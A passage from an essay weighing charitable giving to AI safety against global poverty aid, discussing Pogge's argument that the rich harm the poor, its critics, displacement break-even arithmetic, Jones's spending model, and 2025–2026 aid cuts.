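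The economist Brigitte Roth Tran makes a stronger argument in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017). She argues that a foundation may do well to invest in a company whose activities it opposes, because the shares can pay most when those activities and the need for grants are growing. An AI safety donor who keeps her shares would have more to spend if AI advances quickly and less if it stalls.

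Suppose a foundation holds AI shares that are equally likely to end up worth 250 or 50. It can keep them or sell them for a mixed portfolio that will be worth 150 either way. Suppose also that a dollar of safety work does 3 units of good when the danger is high and 1 unit when it is low. The table shows the average good from each choice.

| | Keep AI shares | Sell and diversify |
|---|---|---|
| Danger is high when AI shares are high | 400 | 300 |
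| Danger is high when AI shares are low | 200 | 300 |

In the top row, a boom in AI increases both the danger and the value of the foundation's shares, so keeping them does more good. In the bottom row, an accident or a reckless price war makes AI more dangerous while investors pull out, so the foundation has the least money when the need is greatest. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real disagreement. A donor who mainly fears rapid progress has a reason to hold the shares, while one who mainly fears accidents has a reason to sell.

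Holding shares also takes time to pay off. A donor who expects dangerous AI in three years gains little from shares she plans to sell in ten. She could sell enough now to cover three years of grants, starting with those to evaluators of the company whose shares she owns, and keep the rest in case she needs it later.

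## Is global poverty also a harm that the rich impose?

Donors who own AI shares may have helped create the danger they now pay to reduce, and rich donors in general may have helped cause global poverty. The argument for preferring aid treats AI risk as a harm that particular people created, but assumes that nobody in particular caused poverty.

In *Real World Justice*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge (2005) complains that citizens of rich countries see poverty as "an occasion for assistance" and don't realise how deeply they are implicated in it. If he is right, a donor who buys malaria nets is more like the builder coming back with a board than the passer-by.

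### Pogge's argument

Many people think the duty not to harm others is stricter than the duty to help them. Pogge starts from the stricter duty so that his conclusion should persuade even people who think charity is optional. His argument in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) is roughly as follows.

1. All countries live under shared international rules on trade, lending, patents and the recognition of governments, and rich countries have the most power over these rules.
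2. Under these rules, severe poverty foreseeably continues on a massive scale.
3. Different rules are feasible, and far fewer people would be severely poor under them.
4. Rules that foreseeably lead to severe poverty that better rules would avoid are unjust.
5. Whoever imposes unjust rules harms the people who are poor because of them.

In *Baselines for Determining Harm*, Pogge holds today's citizens of rich countries responsible only for the recent design of the rules, so the argument does not depend on colonialism. He also thinks they share the blame with the ruling elites of most poor countries.

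The third step matters most. Pogge believes that minor changes to a few rules would prevent most severe poverty. He estimates that giving the poor secure access to basic necessities would take an extra 1% of what the world produces, leaving the rich with 79% instead of 80%. If such a world had come into existence yesterday, he argues, nobody would doubt that the poor had the stronger claim to that 1%. Anyone who doubts it in the real world must think that history has strengthened the claim of the rich.

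### Oil, tariffs and patents

Suppose a general overthrows the elected government of an oil-producing country. Other states soon treat him as the country's ruler, so he can sell its oil and pass legal ownership to the buyers, which a thief selling stolen goods generally cannot do. Pogge calls this power the resource privilege. A second power, the borrowing privilege, lets the general take out loans in the country's name that later governments must repay. Both privileges make coups more tempting and help the winner pay his soldiers. Pogge uses Nigeria's oil revenues to show how money that raises a country's average income can leave most of its people poorer.

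Pogge's second example is trade. As Patten summarises the complaint in *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?*, the World Trade Organization (WTO) let rich countries keep high tariffs on goods from poor countries and spend hundreds of billions of dollars on farm subsidies, while it required poor countries to remove their own trade barriers. Pogge supports free trade, but objects that rich countries have opened their markets too little.

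WTO rules also require most members to grant 20-year patents on new medicines. Suppose a pill costs $1 to make and its patent holder charges $50. A patient who could pay $2 goes without it, although another factory would sell it to her at that price. Pogge has proposed a public fund that would pay drug companies according to how much their medicines improve health, if they sell those medicines near cost. The poorest countries are temporarily exempt from the patent rules, but the exemption helps them less if the countries that could make cheap copies for them are not exempt.

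### Aid as compensation

An ordinary citizen cannot repeal a tariff and can hardly stop taking part in the world economy. Pogge therefore allows her to make up for her share of the harm by working for reform or by protecting its victims. On this view, a donation to a malaria charity can be part of what she owes for that harm.

*How Might Financial Aid Form a Part of the Negative Duty* sets two conditions for somebody to have a duty not to harm. A reasonably competent observer must be able to recognise the duty, and the person must be able to fulfil it. Compensation helps with the second condition, because people can give money even when they can't leave the world economy. The first is harder to meet, since few people could say how much harm they do by paying taxes or buying petrol.

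Pogge's figures allow a rough estimate of what each rich person owes. If the rich receive 80% of the world's income and owe one of those 80 percentage points, each of them owes 1.25% of their income, or $1,250 a year for someone who earns $100,000. This assumes that they all owe in proportion to income. Someone who lobbied for a harmful tariff would presumably owe more.

Nets are an imperfect way to make up for this harm, because a cotton subsidy may hurt a farmer in Mali while the net protects a child in Malawi. But nets at least go to the very poor, the group that Pogge says the rules harm, whereas AI puts everybody at risk. Pogge would also replace some voluntary gifts with a Global Resources Dividend, under which governments would pay into a fund for the poor a small part of the value of the natural resources they use or sell.

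### Are the poor worse off than they would have been?

The claim that the rules harm the poor means that the poor are worse off than in some other situation, and much of the dispute is about which situation to use for the comparison. Risse considers three in *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?*

Risse's first comparison is with the past. About 75% of the world's population lived on less than $1 a day in 1820, adjusted for prices, compared with slightly more than 20% when Risse wrote. Life expectancy in developing countries rose from 44 to 64 years in the second half of the twentieth century. By this standard, the global order has greatly benefited the poor. The second comparison is with a world that Europeans never conquered, but Risse thinks nobody can know what that world would have been like. The third is with an imaginary state of nature in which people share resources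 fairly. Risse says this comparison could show only that something is wrong, not who is to blame.

Pogge instead asks whether the poor are worse off than anyone would be under just rules. For this purpose, he requires only that the rules fulfil human rights as far as is reasonably possible. He also answers Risse's averages with the number of people living on less than $2 a day, which was about 2.5 billion in both 1987 and 2004, although their share of the population fell from 50% to 39%.

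Poverty has fallen a good deal since then, and the number of young children who die each year has roughly halved. Pogge would say that this does not answer his complaint, because American slaves would still have had a full claim to freedom in 1845 even if they had become a smaller share of the population, with better food and fewer whippings. Risse had objected to a similar comparison with racial segregation in the American South, on the grounds that segregation had identifiable perpetrators and gave one group an inferior status within a single society. Pogge replies that the world now has a single society too, as Risse himself says, and that its politically influential elite are the perpetrators. He accepts that no law assigns the poor an inferior status, but argues that slavery would have been no more acceptable if anybody could have fallen into it by failing to repay a loan.

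Pogge has the stronger argument, because progress cannot excuse harm that people could easily avoid. But the slavery example assumes that poverty is easily avoidable too, which he needs to prove. Abolishing slavery plainly frees the slaves, but changing trade rules is much less certain to end most poverty. Patten points out that Pogge's book contains almost no sustained empirical analysis of this question, and Pogge admits that solid evidence is hard to obtain.

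### What if the causes are domestic?

Risse favours the view that countries become rich mainly because of good institutions, such as reliable courts and honest officials, and that foreigners can destroy these institutions but can often do little to build them. He doubts that the resource and borrowing privileges explain much, since rulers oppressed their people long before there was a global order to reward them. This is a weak reply to Pogge, who claims only that oil money makes such rulers stronger. On trade, Risse argues that the WTO improved on an earlier system that largely ignored poor countries' concerns. It brought farming and textiles into the negotiations, and its members abolished textile quotas in 2005. He concedes that the patent rules were a setback.

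Finnin, in *Dilemmas of the Institutional Thesis*, notes that Risse accepts that the global order harms the poor in one way, by failing to explore how it could help countries build institutions. Finnin finds it troubling that Risse recognises no duty to redistribute money beyond this, because severe poverty is so urgent that people need help, such as malaria treatment, before institutions can improve.

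Patten presses the point about domestic causes further. He asks what Pogge means by just rules, and thinks that either possible answer causes trouble.

Suppose just rules only have to be fair, with equal tariffs and no farm subsidies. If 18 million people a year die of poverty now and only 2 million would die under fair rules, the present rules cause 16 million deaths a year. Patten would accept that as harm, but he doesn't find the numbers credible. Even rich democracies often neglect their poorest citizens, and a fair trading system would not stop the governments of poor countries from doing the same. Many people would stay poor, and the rich would have no duty to help them under Pogge's argument.

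Suppose instead that just rules are those under which nobody is needlessly poor. Patten imagines two countries, Rich and Poor, that trade without tariffs on either side. Some people in Poor are destitute. They would escape poverty if Rich kept its own market open but let Poor tax Rich's exports, or if the wealthy citizens of Poor accepted reforms at home. It seems unfair to say that Rich harms them by insisting on equal terms when the wealthy citizens of Poor do nothing. Patten concludes that Pogge has relabelled a duty to help as a duty not to harm.

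The lecture slides *An Objection to Pogge* give Pogge's reply that his standard of justice requires more than formally equal rules, but limits which rules anyone may impose on others and does not require anyone to help. This answers part of the relabelling charge, since a state that imposes rules does more than fail to help. It doesn't settle who is responsible when two parties could each have prevented the poverty. Finley's example of the swimmers suggests that both can be, since two people can both be responsible for failing to save the same child. Rich countries and the elites of poor ones could likewise both wrong the destitute, which fits Pogge's description of them as acting together.

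### Is harm the only ground for a duty?

Satz (2005), in *What do we owe the global poor?*, separates two strategies in Pogge's book. The first aims to show that any reasonable moral theory gives us obligations to the poor, whatever ultimately caused their poverty, and she thinks it is very important. The second rests those obligations on the claim that the rich helped to cause the poverty. She criticises this strategy and doubts that every duty to the poor can come from a duty not to harm. A donor who could cheaply save a child dying of a disease still has a reason to do so, even if no trade rule contributed to the disease.

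Gilabert (2005), in *The duty to eradicate global poverty*, similarly argues that causing poverty is sufficient but not necessary for a duty of justice to assist the poor. He thinks some duties to help people we have not harmed are also enforceable duties of justice. If so, governments could tax the rich to pay for aid even if Pogge were wrong about what causes poverty. *Human Rights and Positive Duties* (2005) adds that one could defend Pogge's reforms as ways of helping the poor, without showing that anybody had harmed them.

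### Doing, allowing and enabling

Rich countries may not be responsible in the same way for all the effects of the global order's many rules. In *Responding to Global Poverty*, Barry and Øverland distinguish between doing, allowing and enabling harm. If Bert pushes Anne into a river, he does harm. If Charles watches from the bank, he allows it. If Dora sold Bert a map of the places where Anne walks alone, knowing what he planned, she enabled it. Barry and Øverland count enabling as a way of contributing to harm, and give the example of a rich country that sells arms to a dictator who uses them to terrorise his people.

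Buying oil from the general is enabling in this sense. A tariff that stops a farmer from selling to willing customers abroad is closer to doing harm. When Rich refuses to give Poor better than equal terms, it seems only to allow poverty. Pogge infers from the possibility of better rules that the rich contribute to poverty, an inference that Barry and Øverland call the feasible alternatives thesis and discuss in a chapter of its own. The distinction between doing, enabling and allowing harm makes this inference doubtful. If better rules are feasible, the rich could prevent some poverty, but the case of Charles on the riverbank shows that someone can be able to prevent a harm without contributing to it.

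But even Charles can become more than a bystander by failing to help. According to a review, *Responding to Global Poverty* requires an innocent bystander to make only a moderate sacrifice, but holds that someone who fails to do so becomes a contributor, who must sacrifice more with each further failure. A rich person who had ignored the poor for 20 years would then owe them more than someone who had just become rich. The same rule would apply to donors who repeatedly refused to pay for AI safety when they had a duty to.

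### What follows for aid and AI safety?

If Pogge is right, a donor in a rich country who has no ties to AI developers has helped to cause global poverty but not AI risk. Her duty to the poor is then primary, and her duty to reduce AI risk is secondary. Aid therefore has a stronger claim on her money than was assumed in the polluter-pays argument.

But it does so only until she has paid what she owes. At 1.25%, someone who had received $10 billion in income over a lifetime would owe $125 million, ignoring interest. The $1 billion that Coefficient Giving budgeted for GiveWell's charities in 2026 is eight times that. Its main donors may well have paid their share of Pogge's debt already, in which case their next dollar of aid would be rescue. His argument has more force against rich people who have given little. (If others refuse to pay their 1.25%, the question of taking up the slack arises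 again, this time for poverty.)

If Barry and Øverland's distinction is a better guide, the primary duty covers a smaller part of global poverty. A donor might owe compensation for the effects of tariffs and oil purchases, but have only a duty of rescue towards people whose poverty is unrelated to either.

If Pogge is entirely wrong, all aid is a duty of rescue. The contrast between the fever and the trench then still holds as long as nobody else is to blame for the poverty, but Patten's example makes that doubtful. If the wealthy citizens of Poor are responsible, a foreign donor who helps the destitute is paying what those citizens owe.

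### Should governments buy the bed nets?

Most countries have joined the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a treaty that requires each state to use the maximum of its available resources to work towards its people's right to health, including by controlling epidemic and endemic diseases. In 2001, African leaders meeting in Abuja, Nigeria, also promised to spend at least 15% of their budgets on health, but most of their governments have usually missed that target. A donor who buys malaria nets is therefore often paying for something that a government should have bought first. The studies of health aid suggest that the government may respond by spending less of its own money on health.

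Suppose a country has 30 million people at risk of malaria. If a $5 net protects two people for three years, protecting them all costs $25 million a year. How closely a government that doesn't buy the nets resembles a developer that refuses to pay depends on what it would have to give up. A government with a budget of $10 billion that buys fighter jets instead is in much the same position as a rich developer that refuses. A government with a budget of $1 billion might find the $25 million only by closing schools or buying fewer vaccines. That government is more like a bankrupt developer, whose share others have to divide among themselves.

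A donor who won't fund AI safety because developers should pay for it should have the same hesitation about funding bed nets in the first country, but not in the second. The donor could also fulfill a second-order duty in the first country by supporting local groups that press the government to spend more on health.

A government that fails to protect its citizens from malaria still differs from an AI developer, because the government did not create the risk. A developer that fails to control a risk it created has a stronger duty to pay. But a government exists partly to protect its citizens, so it cannot excuse itself on the grounds that it did not cause their disease.

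### Which donors contribute to which harm?

The answer depends on what a donor did and where her money came from. The table is based on the assumption that Pogge is at least partly right about poverty.

| Donor | Part in global poverty | Part in AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Founder of an AI developer in a rich country | Shares responsibility for the rules with other rich citizens | Does it, by deciding how the company builds and releases models |
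| Early investor in the developer | The same | Enables it, by supplying money |
| Saver who bought the developer's shares after the listing | The same, in proportion to income | Very little, since the money usually went to another investor |
| Supermarket owner | The same as other rich citizens | Bystander, or at most a customer |
| Heir to a drug company that lobbied for strict patent rules | More than most, because the company helped to shape the rules | Bystander |
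| Oil trader who buys from dictators | Enables it directly | Bystander |
| Wealthy citizen of a poor country | On Patten's view, may owe help before foreigners do | Bystander |

The early investor's contribution to AI risk is easier to show than the supermarket owner's contribution to poverty. The investor chose one company and could have declined to invest, while the supermarket owner was born into a trading system he cannot leave and may have voted against its worst rules. The oil trader's case is as clear as the investor's, and it doesn't depend on Pogge's larger claim about the global order.

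Some donors may have contributed to both harms. Moskovitz and Tuna gave up the profit on their early stake in Anthropic, but their money had already helped build the company. They may therefore have a primary duty to pay for AI safety, in addition to whatever they owe the poor as rich Americans.

Paying one of these debts would not settle the other, and they may differ in size. Suppose an investor has received $10 billion in income and owns 2% of a developer that underspends on safety by $1 billion a year. By Pogge's figures, she owes the poor $125 million in total. If her debt for AI equals what she gains from the underspending, she owes $20 million for every year it continues.

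## How far does this weaken AI safety's claim against aid?

The polluter-pays argument ends by claiming that AI safety has a weaker claim on charitable money than aid, because developers owe the cost of safety. "Weaker claim" could mean any of three things:

- A gift to AI safety does less good than it seems to, because developers respond by spending less themselves.
- The donor's duty to pay for AI safety is less strict than her duty to give aid.
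- The people whom AI endangers are entitled to less help than the people whom poverty endangers.

A donor could accept one of these without accepting the others.

### How much displacement would favour aid?

Let V be the good that a dollar of safety work does and W the good that a dollar of aid does. If d and e are their displacement rates, a donated dollar does equal good in either cause when

V(1 − d) = W(1 − e)

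Suppose V is three times W and e is 0.2, slightly above Federspiel and Borghi's recent estimate for health aid. A dollar given to aid then does 0.8W of good. A dollar given to safety does more good than that as long as d is below about 0.73, meaning developers cut their own safety spending by less than about 73 cents for every dollar donated.

The table gives the break-even d for other values of V, and for the higher displacement of 46 cents that Murray and colleagues estimated.

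| V compared with W | Break-even d if e = 0.2 | Break-even d if e = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 1.5 times | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 2 times | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 3 times | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 10 times | 0.92 | 0.95 |

If V is three times W, displacement probably rules out funding product reliability, which developers would mostly pay for anyway, but not research on verifying a treaty. So displacement is a reason to avoid certain safety grants, and it counts against the whole cause only if V is close to W.

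The break-even condition leaves out what governments and developers do with the money they save. Suppose each dollar a government saves does half as much good as a dollar of aid, and each dollar a developer saves does that much harm. With V still three times W and e at 0.2, the break-even d falls from 0.73 to 0.6.

### What if V is very uncertain?

Nobody can measure V well. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is very dangerous and safety work does 11 times as much good as aid, and an 80% chance that it does only as much good as aid. On average, V is still three times W. If d is 0.5 in both cases, a dollar given to safety does 1.5W of good on average, compared with 0.8W for a dollar given to aid.

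A donor who wants to do the most good on average should therefore choose safety, and her break-even d is still 0.73. But there is an 80% chance that safety does only 0.5W, in which case aid would have been the better choice. A donor who wants to be fairly sure of helping someone could reasonably choose aid. Spreading her money over many safety grants wouldn't protect her much, because they would all do less good if the danger turned out to be small.

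The answer changes more if displacement depends on how dangerous AI is. Developers might recognise a serious danger and pay to reduce it, so that d is 0.9 if AI is very dangerous and 0.1 if it isn't. A dollar for safety then does only 0.94W on average, barely more than aid. If developers in a dangerous race neglect safety instead, d might be 0.1 if AI is very dangerous and 0.9 if it isn't. The average d is then 0.74, just past the break-even point, yet a dollar for safety does 2.06W on average. A donor should therefore ask what developers would pay for if AI were very dangerous, because safety spending can do the most good in that case.

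She should also discount estimates of V from people who already favour AI safety. If she moves an estimate of 3W halfway towards W, the break-even d falls to 0.6.

### Are the people at risk entitled to less?

Suppose one child has fallen into the builder's uncovered trench, another has collapsed with a fever, and a passer-by can help only one of them. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* holds that a rescuer in this position may save either without wronging the other, but wrongs both if she saves neither. The child in the trench has as good a claim to her help as the child with the fever. The builder's failure gives the child in the trench an additional claim against the builder, but does not weaken that child's claim on everyone else.

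If the builder is on his way to the child in the trench, the passer-by should certainly help the child with the fever, who has nobody else to turn to. She should do so because her help would make less difference to the child in the trench, which the displacement rate already takes into account. A donor who lowered her estimate for displacement and then also treated the victims' claim as weaker would be counting the same consideration twice.

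AI risk also differs from malaria in that it is uncertain and most of its possible victims are not yet in visible trouble. These differences may affect V, but they don't affect who should pay. An asteroid is a useful comparison because nobody causes it. If an asteroid and an AI disaster were equally likely to kill a woman in Malawi, it would be strange to say she was entitled to more protection from the asteroid because no company had caused it.

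The two groups of victims also overlap. A child who needs a malaria net is just as entitled to protection from AI when an AI developer has failed to provide it.

### When the duty is the donor's own

The argument is stronger if "weaker claim" refers to the donor's duty. In *Global Justice*, Yuan follows Pogge in holding that we have a stricter duty to reduce harms we cause than harms we could merely prevent. If they are right, a donor has to consider her own part in each harm as well as the good her money does.

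Suppose donors count good done under their own primary duty double. A supermarket owner who still owes the poor for her part in unjust trade rules would then value a dollar of aid at 1.6W, and safety would beat aid only if d were below 0.47. An early investor in an AI developer who had already paid her debt to the poor would instead double the value of safety, which would beat aid if d were below about 0.87.

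Nobody knows whether double is the right weight, and a fixed weight would still apply after the donor had paid her debt. It makes more sense for her to set aside what she owes for each harm and then compare V with W for the rest of her money. The investor in the earlier example owed the poor $125 million in total and $20 million for a year of AI risk. If she has $200 million to give this year, $145 million is already committed and she can spend the other $55 million where it does the most good.

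If she has only $100 million, she can't pay both debts this year. She should start with the one where delay does more damage, but she still owes the rest.

A donor must put her own primary duty first if she contributed to the harm, hasn't yet paid her share, and could reduce the harm or compensate its victims by paying. An emergency can justify a delay. Someone on her way to repay a neighbour £50 should stop to save a drowning child even if the water ruins the money, but she still owes the neighbour. Similarly, a donor who owes money to the poor could first pay for urgent work to prevent an AI disaster, if that work would clearly save many more lives, and then pay her debt.

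If a donor has no unpaid debts, both aid and AI safety are forms of rescue, and philosophers disagree about how free she is to choose between them. Singer thinks she should do the most good. Miller gives her more freedom, because his strict duty of rescue applies to people nearby. In his view, a man hurrying to catch a plane to run a famine relief operation must stop for a drowning child in front of him, even if more people will die in the famine. Neither a malaria charity nor a research institute puts a donor in that position, so on Miller's view she could choose aid just because she resents covering a developer's costs. That resentment is a reasonable tiebreaker between causes that do similar good, but a poor reason to let many more people die.

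Pogge himself gives cost-effectiveness a large role. The philosopher Lisa Fuller quotes his rule that human rights organisations should choose projects by their expected moral value per dollar over the long run. His view that the rich cause poverty is mainly about why they owe money, and he would choose which projects to fund by their results.

Yuan adapts Pogge's rules to individual donors. Other things being equal, a donor should prevent more serious harms before lesser ones, protect more people rather than fewer, choose cheaper projects, and give priority to those who would otherwise suffer most. Yuan adds that donors should respect the views of the people they help about what is harmful, and should redress any distinct wrongs they have helped to cause.

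Yuan puts existing and near-term suffering first, and criticises the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to give where they can do the most good, for treating extinction as the overriding concern. This argument favours nets over research that might matter in a thousand years, but it favours them less strongly over research on a disaster that could kill people alive today. The rule about redressing distinct wrongs would also direct some donors to AI safety, starting with those who financed developers.

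### Jones's estimate

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to work out how much society as a whole should spend in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He considers people who care only about their own lives. American regulators value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual gross domestic product (GDP) per person of about $85,000. Jones also notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was roughly 0.3%.

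How much to spend on AI safety depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's model, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of an average person's consumption. With deliberately low values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 years for the value of life, the right-hand side is 1.8%. Jones concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk could be worthwhile.

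Jones's full model gives much larger figures. In the baseline case, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The average across 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions was 8.1%. In about a third of the simulations, the best amount was zero because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce.

The larger figures look too high on Jones's assumptions. He puts average consumption at $56,000 a year, so giving up 15.8% of it for ten years would cost about $88,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. Jones seems to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with one year's lost consumption. With the same correction, the 1.8% would become about 0.18% a year. That is still around $52 billion for the United States, or 28 times what the philanthropists in the first table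 expected to give in 2026. Jones says he can't give an exact figure in an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school.

Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which society would give up at least 10% of its consumption every year even if the risk were only about 1%. But this is what people should pay to remove the risk completely, which no amount of spending can currently do.

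### Adding foreign aid to the model

A later extension of Jones's model allows for people who also care about strangers. It divides income between consumption, foreign aid and AI safety, and estimates how much people care from the part of government aid that saves lives. Safety work protects strangers too, so people willing to pay for aid should also be willing to pay more for safety. If selfish people should spend 1.8% of GDP on safety, the extension implies that people with this modest amount of altruism should spend about 4%. Any error in the 1.8% carries over to the 4%.

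Neither model determines who should pay, so even if 1.8% of GDP is the right total, developers might owe all of it. A town can work out that repairing a bridge is worth $10 million without knowing whose lorry damaged it. Jones leaves open whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that he doesn't specify who would do the spending, but suggests that each national government could do it for its own citizens.

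The models don't settle a donor's choice either, because they mainly compare safety with what people would otherwise buy for themselves. A donor has already decided to give the money away and wants to know whether it would do more good spent on safety or on aid.

A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is a factor of ten) objected that the charities GiveWell recommends save a life for about $5,000, about 1/2,000 of Jones's $10 million. But the two figures measure different things, as the post's author replied. The $10 million is what a life is worth to the people paying, and the $5,000 is what it costs to save one. Similarly, a family may value its house at $300,000 and protect it with a $20 smoke alarm.

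The fair comparison is what each cause spends to save a life. AI safety does badly on this test under Jones's baseline assumptions. He assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the risk that money can remove, or a quarter of the total risk. For the United States, this means the first $1 billion would reduce the chance of extinction by about 1 in 8 million. With eight billion people at risk, that saves about 1,000 lives on average, at $1 million each. A regulator would consider this good value, but GiveWell's charities could save 200 times as many people with the same money.

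To match those charities, $1 billion of safety work would have to reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 40,000, or by 1 in 25,000 if d is 0.5 and e is 0.2. That is possible, because Jones's assumption is about spending trillions of dollars, and the best early projects could reduce the risk by far more per dollar. If the $1.85 billion that philanthropists expected to give in 2026 reduced the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.98%, it would save lives at about $1,200 each, although the next dollar would probably do less than the average one.

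These figures count only people alive today, and they treat saving a young child from malaria the same as saving an adult of any age. A donor who values future generations, or who counts years of life instead of lives, would get different answers. The extension agrees that people already committed to giving should fund whatever saves lives most cheaply.

### Government aid budgets

Official aid fell sharply while spending on AI safety was growing. According to preliminary figures from the OECD (2026), members of its donor committee gave $174.3 billion in 2025. Adjusted for inflation, this was 23.1% less than in 2024, the largest annual fall on record. *ODA in historic decline*, from the sustainable development think tank IISD, reports that American aid fell by 56.9%, accounting for three-quarters of the total drop.

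In *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026), the OECD projects that aid will fall by a further 6.9% in 2026. It expects health aid to be 29–46% lower in 2026 than in 2024, and aid for malaria control to be up to 59.6% lower. Malawi gets about 60% of its health funding from abroad, and the OECD expects the country's health aid from individual donor countries to halve over the same two years.

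AI safety did not cause these cuts. The OECD's explanations include defence spending, domestic priorities and pressure on public finances. Aid fell by roughly $52 billion in 2025 alone. If philanthropists had moved their entire $1.85 billion for AI safety into aid, they would have replaced less than 4% of that loss. The projected fall in health aid is smaller, at $5–8 billion, and the same money could replace roughly 23–37% of it.

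The cuts make aid more attractive to private donors. When an official donor leaves, good programmes lose funding, so the next private dollar may do more good. If this raises W by half, a V that was three times W is now twice W, and the break-even d falls from 0.73 to 0.6.

But the cuts also weaken the contrast between the two causes. Many rich countries promised to give 0.7% of their national income in aid, though Yuan notes that the United States never did. The OECD forecasts that its donor countries will give 0.23% in 2026. A private donor who pays for nets in Malawi may therefore be filling a gap left by rich countries' governments as well as Malawi's own.

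Unlike a philanthropist, a finance minister can make developers pay. She could fund safety research through a levy on them and leave the aid budget alone. If she cuts aid to pay for safety instead, she makes the world's poorest people cover a cost that developers owe.

Governments can also justify safety spending as protection for their own citizens. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't rely on longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the distant future, because it could demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

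Governments may not spend the money, however. Chevalier looks at asteroid defence, where there is no polluter to charge. The United States spent less than $2 billion on it between 2015 and 2024, which by her rough estimate implies that it valued an American life at about $0.75 million over ten years, a tenth of the benchmark she takes from Jones. Europe spent even less per person, and most other countries spent almost nothing. Governments therefore underspend on catastrophic risks even when they can't expect a company to pay.

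Chevalier also warns that if the United States pays for AI safety research, other countries may rely on it instead of funding their own. US spending would then displace spending by other governments.

### Should donors wait for developers to pay?

A donor who believes developers will soon pay for safety could keep her money until she finds out if they do. Whether this makes sense depends on what she loses by waiting.

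Suppose a dollar given to a safety project this year would do 3 units of good, and a dollar of aid would do 0.8 after displacement. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance a developer will pay for the same project next year. If the donor waits and the developer pays, she can give her money to aid and do 0.8 units of good per dollar. If the developer doesn't pay, she can still fund the project, but a year late.

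If the delay does no damage, waiting gives an average gain of 1.9, compared with 1.5 for paying now. If the delay reduces the project's value from 3 to 2, waiting gives 1.4 and paying now gives 2. She should pay now if a year's delay would lose more value than the chance that the developer will pay multiplied by the good she could do with aid. Here that is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4 units, so she should wait only if the delay would reduce the project's value by less than about 13%.

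Delay harms some projects more than others. If research needs five years to produce a usable method and starts only four years before the danger arrives, it will finish too late. A routine test of a finished model can wait until just before release, and the developer may well have agreed to pay by then. Better AI tools could also make some research cheaper next year, which is a reason to delay that work.

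In Jones's model, the best amount to spend is 10.2% of GDP a year if the danger comes in 20 years, and 16.9% if it comes in five. The levels are doubtful for the reason already given, but it makes sense that a society with fewer years to prepare should spend more each year.

The harm from delay is more certain in aid. If saving a life costs $5,000, $1 million saves about 200 people this year. A donor who invests the money at 5% could save about 210 people next year if prices stay the same, but the 200 she could have saved this year will be dead. Waiting for governments to restore their aid budgets is also unpromising, because the OECD projects that aid in 2028 will be 9.9% lower than in 2025.

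A donor who waits to fund a safety project can spend this year's budget on bed nets and reconsider the project with next year's, when she will know whether the developer has paid.
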